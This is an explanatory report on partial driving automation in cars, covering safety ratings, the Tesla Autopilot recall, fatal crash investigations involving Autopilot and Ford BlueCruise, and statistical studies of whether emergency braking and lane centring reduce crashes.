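The IIHS published its first safeguard ratings for partial automation in March 2024. For a good rating, a system has to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly and use more than one kind of signal. If the driver still does not respond, it has to slow the car, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive. The driver must initiate or confirm lane changes, and the system must not work with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off.

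The IIHS rated 14 systems, and none was good. Eleven were poor, including both of Tesla's. General Motors' Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems were marginal, and Lexus's Teammate was acceptable. The IIHS tested the Teslas with software from before the December 2023 recall, so their ratings do not measure the recall's effect.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, began grading assisted driving in 2020. It scored how much each car assisted the driver and how well it kept the driver engaged, then used the lower score as the combined result. Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so its combined result was 36. This rule gives carmakers a reason not to add assistance without also keeping drivers engaged.

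Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol makes driver monitoring a larger part of the ordinary star rating. It rewards continuous tracking of the head and eyes and gives the most credit if the car adapts its assistance to the driver's state, for example by giving a distracted driver an earlier collision warning. It also rewards cars that recognise signs of impairment or bring themselves to a safe stop if the driver becomes unresponsive.

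An earlier warning could help even if nothing keeps the driver attentive. At 120 km/h, one extra second gives the driver another 33 metres. Warning earlier would also produce more unnecessary warnings, but only for drivers who are looking away, and they need warnings more. Both organisations rate what the car does, but neither measures whether ordinary drivers respond better to an unexpected hazard, so a high rating is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

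### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all its vehicles on American roads. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, looking at crashes, human factors and how well the car kept drivers engaged. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed the recall after discussions with the agency and wrote in the filing that the prominence and scope of Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

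Tesla's remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent. It also added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, and when they used it outside controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive would eventually lose access to Autosteer, according to the remedy quoted by Teslarati.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 affected cars, or 98.8%, as having received the software update. That figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

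Within months, in April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it (ABC 17 News, *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*). The agency also knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update (PropertyCasualty360, *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*, 2024).

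The 20 crashes alone don't show that the remedy failed, because even a very good remedy would leave some crashes among two million cars. Judging it would require knowing how many miles were driven with Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA's own test is more informative. With the cabin camera obscured, its testers could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The test doesn't show whether the warnings improved when the camera had a clear view.

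### Videos of sleeping drivers

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. His letter cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of such drivers in moving cars, 17 of them posted in 2026 (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026). Some drivers told NBC News that they had evaded the camera's monitoring.

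In the letter, Krishnamoorthi asks whether NHTSA has tested the monitoring when the camera is obstructed or the driver's eyes are hard to see, what crash data it has on inattentive drivers, and what findings would lead it to demand a recall. He wanted answers by 30 September. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Tesla and the regulators did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

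The videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep, because a case appears only if somebody notices the driver, films them and posts the clip. Hypothetically, 17 videos would represent 1,700 sleeping drivers if one case in 100 were posted, or 1.7 million if one in 100,000 were. A rise in the number of clips could mean more drivers falling asleep, more Teslas or more people looking out for sleeping drivers.

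ClubAlfa's *Tesla, automobilisti sorpresi a dormire mentre l'auto continua a viaggiare* notes that the authorities have not confirmed the videos of apparently sleeping drivers as actual incidents. A driver may be pretending to sleep or just looking down. Carscoops describes one clip in which it is unclear whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. A short video also doesn't show whether the car was already warning the driver or stopped soon afterwards.

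A single authentic clip of a driver sleeping for several minutes would still show that the monitoring can miss a sleeping driver. To estimate how often this happens, NHTSA would need Tesla's records of warnings, lock-outs, eye closure and distance driven, and ideally an independent check of a sample of cabin recordings.

In the letter, Krishnamoorthi also objects to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving), which a Tesla software update reportedly introduced. He argues that the message encourages people to use the system just when they may be less able to supervise it. The car might well steer better than a driver who is nodding off, which could prevent a crash in the next kilometre. But someone who turns the system on and keeps driving for another hour would be supervising it while drowsy, so telling them to stop and rest would be safer.

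### Can a camera justify taking the hands off the wheel?

The argument for hands-off driving with a camera is that gaze indicates attention better than grip does. Drivers can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and in Volvo's experiments, hands-on reminders showed no benefit when drivers already received reminders to watch the road. A hands-off system with a good camera might therefore be safer than a hands-on system that measures only steering torque.

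A camera can detect that a driver has looked away only after it happens, and the rules allow several more seconds before the car has to respond. Until then, a driver who is reading cannot serve as a fallback for anything that develops quickly. Systems that check for hands on the wheel have the same delay, so this is an argument against relying on either kind of monitoring to excuse the system's errors.

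Having hands on the wheel matters more when the steering itself fails. In the 800-metre bend described earlier, a car that stops steering begins to leave its lane after about 1.1 seconds. Drivers who had been typing on a mounted tablet took 1.33 seconds on average just to get their hands back on the wheel after a request. An attentive driver with their hands in their lap would probably be faster, but would first have to notice the drift without a request. A driver who is holding the wheel may feel it straighten. Volvo's experiments tested an obstacle about three seconds ahead, so they provide little evidence about this kind of failure.

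Hands-off driving may also suggest to drivers that they no longer need to supervise. Super Cruise tracks drivers' gaze and lets them take their hands off the wheel. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of its users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. People who buy different cars may have different attitudes to begin with, but the result shows that camera monitoring doesn't reliably make drivers understand that they are still supervising.

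The May 2026 draft would extend hands-off driving to more roads (see "What does the driver remain obliged to do?"), with some precautions. The car would have to confirm the type of road for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds before it could stop prompting the driver to hold the wheel. It would also have to prompt the driver to hold the wheel at least seven seconds before that type of road ended, which is about 250 metres at 130 km/h. This advance prompt helps with a limit the car can detect in advance, but not with a sudden steering error.

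Hands-off driving is therefore easier to defend if the manufacturer can show that the car drifts out of its lane slowly enough for an attentive driver to reach the wheel, or that a second steering system takes over until then. A useful trial would give every driver the same camera-based reminders and randomly assign half of them to keep their hands on the wheel. After several weeks of use, it would test everyone on a closed track by making the automated steering fail in a bend without an alert.

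## What happened in crashes where the driver did not step in?

In March 2018 a Tesla steered itself out of its lane on a Californian motorway without alerting its driver, who died in the crash. Such crashes show how drivers perform as the fallback in real traffic, often after months of ordinary use, conditions that no experiment can reproduce. Some of the cars recorded what their sensors detected and where the driver was looking, so investigators can work out fairly precisely how many seconds the driver had to step in.

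### Mountain View: the car leaves its lane

The Tesla, a Model X, was heading south through Mountain View on US Highway 101 with Autopilot on. The lane to its left was about to split off as an exit. A gore, a widening triangle of road surface that traffic is not supposed to enter, separated the two lanes. A concrete barrier stood at the far end of the gore, behind a device meant to absorb the force of a crash.

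According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot steered the car left into the gore, the area between two diverging roads, because of limitations in its vision software. Autopilot did not detect the barrier there, so it accelerated towards the speed the driver had set. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph (114 km/h). The collision warning gave no alert, the emergency brake did not activate, and the driver took no evasive action.

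The gore was 192 metres long, so at that speed the driver had at most about six seconds to steer back. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel in that time. It had reminded him three times to hold the wheel during nearly 19 minutes of continuous use, according to the IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018). The NTSB thinks a game on his phone was probably distracting him.

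ABC7 News, citing NTSB documents, reported that the car had steered towards the same spot on several earlier trips and that the driver had had to take control to stay in his lane. In Nkusi's simulator experiment, drivers who had already experienced the system's limits reacted faster to a new failure, but experience of an error helps only if the driver is looking when it happens again.

In this crash the automation created the danger, and a person steering manually would probably have stayed in the lane. The damage also depended on the protective device, which another car had crushed 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the device had been working.

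### Trucks across the road

The first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was driving on a highway when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

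NHTSA reconstructed the crash and found that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before impact. Neither he nor the automatic emergency braking system slowed the car. Tesla said its sensors had not distinguished the white trailer from the bright sky.

A second Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. A third hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. NHTSA found that an attentive driver would have seen that truck in time to avoid it. Three similar crashes in seven years are too few to calculate a rate, but they make it hard to dismiss the first as a one-off caused by unusual lighting.

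### San Antonio: twelve seconds to see a stopped car

The crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 closely resembled the motorway example. A Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a hands-free partial automation system that works on mapped motorways and monitors the driver's gaze with a camera.

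The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), except for the last moment to brake, which is calculated from an assumed deceleration of 9 m/s².

| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 29 s | The driver had been looking away for at least five seconds, and the car gave a visual and audible alert |
| 12 s | The Honda was in clear view, about 400 metres ahead |
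| 8 s | The car gave a second alert of the same kind |
| 5 to 0 s | The driver looked mainly at the central screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with three brief glances at the road |
| 1.9 s | Last moment to brake and avoid the crash |
| 0 s | Impact at 120 km/h, with no braking or steering by driver or car |

The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station, told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

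The second alert came six seconds before the last moment to brake, which should have been enough. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer. During the last five seconds, the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB says in one passage that he looked at the road for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds in that time, and in another that it was about one second. On either figure, the system could class him as attentive even if he hadn't looked long enough to recognise a stationary car. UN Regulation 171 permits the same 0.2-second reset.

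Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle above 65 mph (105 km/h) if the sensors had never registered that vehicle as moving. Ford wanted to avoid braking for a sign or a bridge. At 75 mph, the cruise control would not have slowed for the Honda even if the sensors had detected it. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit. A driver who had watched the car slow for moving traffic for thousands of miles would have had no obvious way to discover the limit.

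Another driver had come upon the Honda between five and 15 seconds before the crash, by her own estimate. Her car had no cruise control, so she was controlling her own speed, and she changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. Her account supports the NTSB's view that an attentive driver could at least have started to react, though one case does not show that most drivers would have avoided the Honda.

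### Philadelphia: eyes forward, phone in hand

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both men died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

This car saved more data than the one in San Antonio:

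| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26 s | The car alerted the driver, who had been looking away for at least five seconds |
| About 5 s | The Elantra could have come into view, unless a car ahead was hiding it |
| 2.0 s | The sensors tracked a moving car, probably one swerving around the Elantra, but not the Elantra itself, 64 metres ahead |
| 1.8 s | Last moment to brake and avoid the crash |
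| 1.6 to 0.6 s | The sensors registered no vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | The sensors registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| Under 0.2 s | The software requested a collision warning, which may never have reached the driver |
| 0 s | Impact, with no braking or steering by driver or car |

According to the driver monitoring system, the driver looked ahead throughout the last five seconds, and it classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the camera saved two seconds before the impact shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object that resembles a phone. The crash may therefore differ from those on Volvo's test track, where some drivers watched the road and still did nothing.

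The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using a phone. It could not examine the phone, and the records show no call or text message at the time. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held in the same line of sight.

She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired. Someone that drunk might have hit the Elantra in any car, so the crash is weak evidence about how BlueCruise affects sober drivers. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date as of March 2026, Newsday reported.

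The car's speed left the driver much less time to react. At 45 mph, she would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly eight seconds, and braking 1.1 seconds before impact would have been enough. Ford's speed-limit function lets drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit, and the car's map still showed the normal limit of 55 mph. BlueCruise also works with that function off, and the car did not record whether the function was on. The NTSB named Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing factor.

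In both Ford crashes, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. Ford points out that the NTSB found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. That finding does not rule out a serious design problem, because a cruise control that does not respond to stationary cars at motorway speed and a timer that restarts after a 0.2-second glance were both working as Ford intended.

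### Why emergency braking did not save them

The cars in the Williston, Mountain View, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes all had automatic emergency braking, and in the two Fords it was switched on. It did not help, for reasons that differed between the crashes.

Tesla had not designed the system in the Mountain View crash to recognise a roadside crash barrier, and no American rule required this. The NTSB recommended adding such barriers, and vehicles seen from the side, to the government's tests.

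The Fords' system could recognise a stationary car, but probably not at that speed in the dark. Ford required the radar and camera together to reach the highest confidence level before the car would brake, to avoid false activations. In Philadelphia the camera never identified a threat, and the detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from the radar alone. Full braking then would have reduced the impact speed only from 72 mph to about 62.

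Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current system of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The manual, however, gave the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles, with a warning that performance could suffer at night. The safety tests of the time did not reveal the system's limits. The US government and the IIHS tested emergency braking for a stationary car at up to 25 mph, Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph, and the Mach-E did well in all of these tests.

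When the radar and camera missed the Elantra, the cruise control missed it too, because it used the same sensors as the emergency brake.

Ford has reason to be cautious about false braking, but there is little evidence on how much harm it does. NHTSA has closed its investigation of sudden braking by Teslas, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", although it added that this was not a finding that no defect exists. Ford may therefore have given too much weight to false activations and too little to missed ones. But a car that braked hard for every doubtful radar echo would brake falsely far more often than those Teslas did, so the investigation doesn't show where the threshold for braking should be.

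Emergency braking can activate too late to prevent a crash. In 2022, NHTSA described a group of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had driven into emergency scenes where police or fire crews were at work. Emergency braking had intervened in about half of them.

FMVSS 127, the American rule for emergency braking, would only partly cover the two Ford crashes, because above 62 mph it requires the car to brake but doesn't specify by how much it must slow down. The NTSB calculated that if the car in San Antonio had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, the impact speed would have been about 39 mph instead of 74. According to research the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

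The NTSB also wants Ford to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. This is sensible, but it would have made no difference in these two crashes.

### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to Tesla's recall of two million cars. As NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets out, its staff had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been fully engaged. The other 467 fell into three groups:

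- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road, usually leaving the lane almost at once.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

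| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

At 120 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs to see the hazard about 3.4 seconds ahead to stop in time. In 59 of the 109 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to see the hazard. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

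These times do not show why the drivers failed to act. A driver reading a message would produce the same record as one who watched the hazard approach and waited for the car to brake. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not engaged enough, which is probably right for most of them, especially when the hazard was visible for more than ten seconds. But it did not have a photograph like the one from Philadelphia for every crash.

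The position of the driver's hands is also a poor guide to whether the driver will step in. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine in Culver City, California. The driver's hands had been on the wheel for only 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, Fortune (2019) reported. But in the 11 crashes at emergency scenes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the cars recorded that all the drivers had their hands on the wheel in the period leading up to impact. None of them took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although video showed that the scenes were visible for eight seconds on average. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average, too late for a handover to help.

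In other crashes, the driver switched off the automated steering by accident. The driver nudged the wheel hard enough to cancel it, perhaps in response to a reminder, and did not realise that they now had to steer. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off.

NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. It said Tesla was an "industry outlier" because the company combined weak checks on attention with a system that was easy to switch on and exerted strong control over the car. The crash reviews covered only Teslas, so they could not support this comparison alone, but NHTSA also tested competitors' cars and requested data from their makers. The competitors' systems it tested let the driver steer a little and then resumed lane centring by themselves, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which may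 discourage people from taking part in the driving.

### Fog, glare and Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigations of Tesla now focus on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the more capable system that drivers must still watch. In October 2024 the agency began examining four crashes in which glare, fog or similar conditions had reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle, citing Reuters, reported that the agency was looking into six more.

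Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software either missed the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. In several, the driving system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Low sun and thick dust are particularly difficult for a human fallback because they can blind the driver and the cameras at the same time. The driver may be asked to take over when they can see least. An early alert would at least let them slow down before taking over.

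Tesla started work on an improved version of the software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspected that some crashes were missing from the count, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

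On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was the third open investigation into Full Self-Driving at the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) is mainly examining whether the system can detect its own poor visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for further data. An engineering analysis is not a finding of a defect, and nine crashes among millions of cars could reflect a rare problem or a badly under-reported one.

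Ford is under investigation as well. NHTSA had three inquiries into BlueCruise pending when the NTSB reached its conclusions, Shepardson reported.

### Why these cases cannot give a crash rate

In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at a screen for most of five seconds while the monitoring system classed him as attentive. One well-documented case is enough to show that this failure can happen and to justify fixing it, but not to estimate how often it happens.

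Manufacturers do not learn of every crash. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, but mostly only those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. A car may also send no report if the impact breaks its antenna or there is no mobile signal.

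NHTSA reviewed 510 reported Tesla incidents from a single year, whereas Ford submitted 35 reports in four and a half years. These counts are weak evidence of which system is safer, because Tesla had more cars using partly automated driving and a better way of hearing about their crashes.

Crash files also leave out every system error that a driver corrected. Suppose drivers using one system correct nine errors in ten, and drivers using another correct 9,999 in 10,000. Investigators who examined only the crashes would find that every driver had failed in both cases. To tell the two systems apart, they would need to know how many errors the drivers had caught and how far the cars had travelled with the automation on. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and that distance. By 2020 the NTSB had classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

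## Do these systems reduce crashes?

Crash records don't include the crashes a system prevented, so researchers estimate these by comparing large numbers of cars with and without the system. They find that cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) have about half as many crashes of the kind it is designed to prevent. They have found no clear benefit from partial automation.

### Half as many front-to-rear crashes

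The largest recent analysis comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and eleven carmakers pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the partnership. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine of the carmakers with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. The records covered each individual vehicle, so there was no need to infer from the model name whether it had automatic emergency braking.

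The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used quasi-induced exposure, a method in which the number of crashes of one type stands in for distance. AEB should reduce crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, but should not affect how often the car is hit from behind. A car that covers twice the distance should be hit from behind about twice as often, with or without AEB.

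| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Was hit from behind | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The effect is one minus the ratio of these ratios:

1 − 0.316/0.756 = 58%

This estimate is too high, because cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons. PARTS used a regression to adjust for model year, the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit and several other factors. That lowered the estimate to 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it accounts only for chance, not errors in the method.

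The benefit rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023, most likely because the technology improved. But very few cars built since 2020 lack AEB, so there was almost nothing to compare the newer cars with. The newer figure therefore depends on the assumption that cars without AEB would have kept improving at the same rate as before.

The method could also overstate the benefit of AEB in particular. If the system often braked for no reason, more of the cars that have it would be hit from behind, which would inflate the stand-in for distance driven. For example, if AEB made a car 10% more likely to be hit from behind, a measured reduction of 49% would correspond to a true reduction of about 44%.

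PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked this using mileage readings for 8.6 million vehicles. Per mile, cars with AEB were hit from behind about as often as cars without it, or less often. This supports the method and suggests that false activations do not cause enough rear-end crashes to show up in the totals.

### Injuries, pedestrians and darkness

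A later analysis of the same data, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), estimated the reductions by severity:

| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEB, front-to-rear | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Pedestrian AEB, single car hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 9% (injury crashes only) | 8% | 10% |
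| Lane departure warning and lane keeping, single car leaving the road | 5% | 9% | Not significant |
| The same with lane centring | 4% | 11% | 12% |

AEB reduces fatal and serious crashes less than moderate ones, perhaps because the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. There were too few deaths for a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone, so these figures do not show that AEB halves deaths in rear-end crashes.

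The result for pedestrians is much weaker. The 9% estimate has a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 13%, and PARTS had too few pedestrian crashes to tell whether the effect differs between daylight and darkness. A 2022 IIHS study found a larger overall reduction, 27%, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. Most American pedestrian deaths happen after dark, when the system may help least.

In front-to-rear crashes, AEB was also less effective in the dark, on curves, on wet or icy roads and for older drivers. It prevented fewer crashes when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, though PARTS had small samples for some of these. AEB showed no statistically significant benefit for heavy-duty pickups.

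The newest report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026), looked for conditions in which cars with a system appear in crashes unexpectedly often. These were again older drivers, curves and wintry roads for AEB, and crashes with 15- to 19-year-olds for pedestrian AEB. PARTS presents these as places to look for improvements, not as estimates of effectiveness. Teenagers may step out more suddenly, or the sensors may handle them worse, and the counts don't show which.

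### Lane centring in the same data

Lane centring is the steering half of partial automation, so the road-departure figures give a first indication of whether partial automation helps. Compared with cars that had no lane assistance, cars with lane centring had 4% fewer road-departure crashes, and cars with only lane departure warning and lane keeping had 5% fewer. Lane centring therefore showed no benefit beyond those two features across all road-departure crashes.

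These small estimates are more fragile than the one for AEB, as the raw counts show:

| System | Reduction in the raw counts | After adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AEB | 58% | 49% |
| Pedestrian AEB | 26% | 9% |
| Lane warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 40% | 4% |

Nearly all of the apparent benefit of lane assistance came from other differences between the cars and their drivers. A 5% error in the adjustment for these differences could erase or double the remaining benefit, but the figure for automatic emergency braking (AEB) would still be close to half.

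PARTS also recorded only which systems were fitted to each car, not whether they were switched on. This matters little for AEB, which most drivers leave on, as the Cadillac owners in the Michigan study did. It matters more for lane centring, which does nothing until the driver engages it. The number of cars hit from behind is also a poor proxy for distance driven here, because cars tend to be hit from behind in traffic but to run off the road on fast rural roads.

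Cars with lane centring showed the least benefit on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where drivers probably use it most. The researchers call this result unintuitive and say it needs more study.

### The same car with and without partial automation

There are good reasons to expect partial automation to prevent crashes. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and fewer lane changes. Lane centring could correct a drift before the car reaches the edge of the lane.

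Cars with partial automation usually also have AEB and lane departure prevention, so comparing them with basic cars would credit partial automation with preventing crashes that AEB prevented. Researchers instead compare versions of the same model at successive levels of equipment. They estimate the effect of partial automation from the difference between cars with only the crash-avoidance features and cars that also have partial automation.

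The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with the IIHS, did this in 2021 with insurance claims. For 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues, claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower with collision warning and AEB, according to CleanTechnica. Adding adaptive cruise control brought no further reduction, and neither did adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation. (The 8% is far below the 49% for AEB partly because these claims include many crashes that AEB isn't designed to prevent, such as bumps in car parks.)

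*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) studied the crash rates of the same Rogues and of BMWs from 2013 to 2017. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with only lane departure prevention. The Rogue results at first looked more promising, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often on motorways and similar roads than those with only AEB or lane departure prevention.

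But Rogues with the system also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have used it. The system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so the likelier explanation is that the people who bought the better-equipped Rogues drove more carefully, or in safer places. The comparison on slower roads is useful because a study of motorways alone would have reported a benefit.

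The mileage data were a weakness. PARTS points out that Cicchino used average mileage for each category of car instead of readings from individual vehicles. If owners of cars with partial automation drove 10% further than the average suggested, their crash rate would look 10% too high, which could hide a modest benefit.

In the IIHS (2024) announcement, the institute's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats." The comparison fairly reflects how weak the evidence for a safety benefit is, but partial automation, unlike those features, steers the car, so it could be preventing some crashes and causing others.

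### What "no detectable benefit" means

A study may find no benefit because it cannot detect one of a realistic size. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers use partial automation for a fifth of the distance they drive, all of it on motorways, and that without the system 6% of their crashes would happen during that driving. Even if the system prevented half of those crashes, total crashes would fall by only 3%.

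To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction r at the usual 95% confidence level, a study needs roughly this many crashes in each of two groups with equal exposure:

N = 2 × (2.8 / ln(1/(1 − r)))²

N is about 17,000 for a 3% reduction, but only about 35 for the 49% reduction that PARTS found for AEB. A study that would easily detect the effect of AEB could therefore miss the effect of a system that halved crashes whenever it was on.

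These studies don't rule out harm either. Experiments give good reason to think that drivers supervise partial automation poorly, but neither HLDI nor Cicchino found that it clearly increased crashes. The harm may be small in ordinary use, the benefits may roughly balance it, or the studies may have been unable to detect it. They also covered older cars, some designed well over a decade ago. Newer systems steer better and often monitor the driver's eyes, but drivers may also trust them more, so the old results could overstate or understate the safety of newer systems.

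### Tesla's crashes per mile

Tesla's own figures seem to show a very large benefit. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 gives one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, and one per 702,000 miles for all driving in the United States. By these figures, Teslas using Autopilot travel about nine times as far per crash as the American average and about six times as far as Teslas driven manually.

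The comparison with the national average is the weaker of the two because Tesla counts mostly airbag crashes, whereas the national figure includes many others. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, and PARTS cites an estimate of 6.2 million police-reported crashes that year. Airbags deploy in about 18% of such crashes, which gives roughly one airbag crash per 2.9 million miles. This rough correction reduces Autopilot's advantage from nine times to about two.

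The remaining comparison is still between fairly new Teslas and all vehicles, including 20-year-old cars without automatic emergency braking. Tesla owners may also be older or richer than the average driver, and age and wealth could both affect how often they crash.

The comparison with other Tesla driving avoids most of these problems because it uses similar cars and counts crashes the same way. Tesla also attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. This rule is sensible because it includes many crashes in which the driver took over too late. But drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

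Suppose that there is one crash per million km in the city and one per four million km on the motorway, and that the system makes no difference to either rate:

| | Share on motorways | Share in the city | Crashes per million km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System on | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 |
| System off | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775 |

The crash rate appears 58% lower with the system on, although the system has no effect on crashes. If the system raised the crash rate by 20% on both types of road, the rate with it on would be 0.39, still about half the rate with it off.

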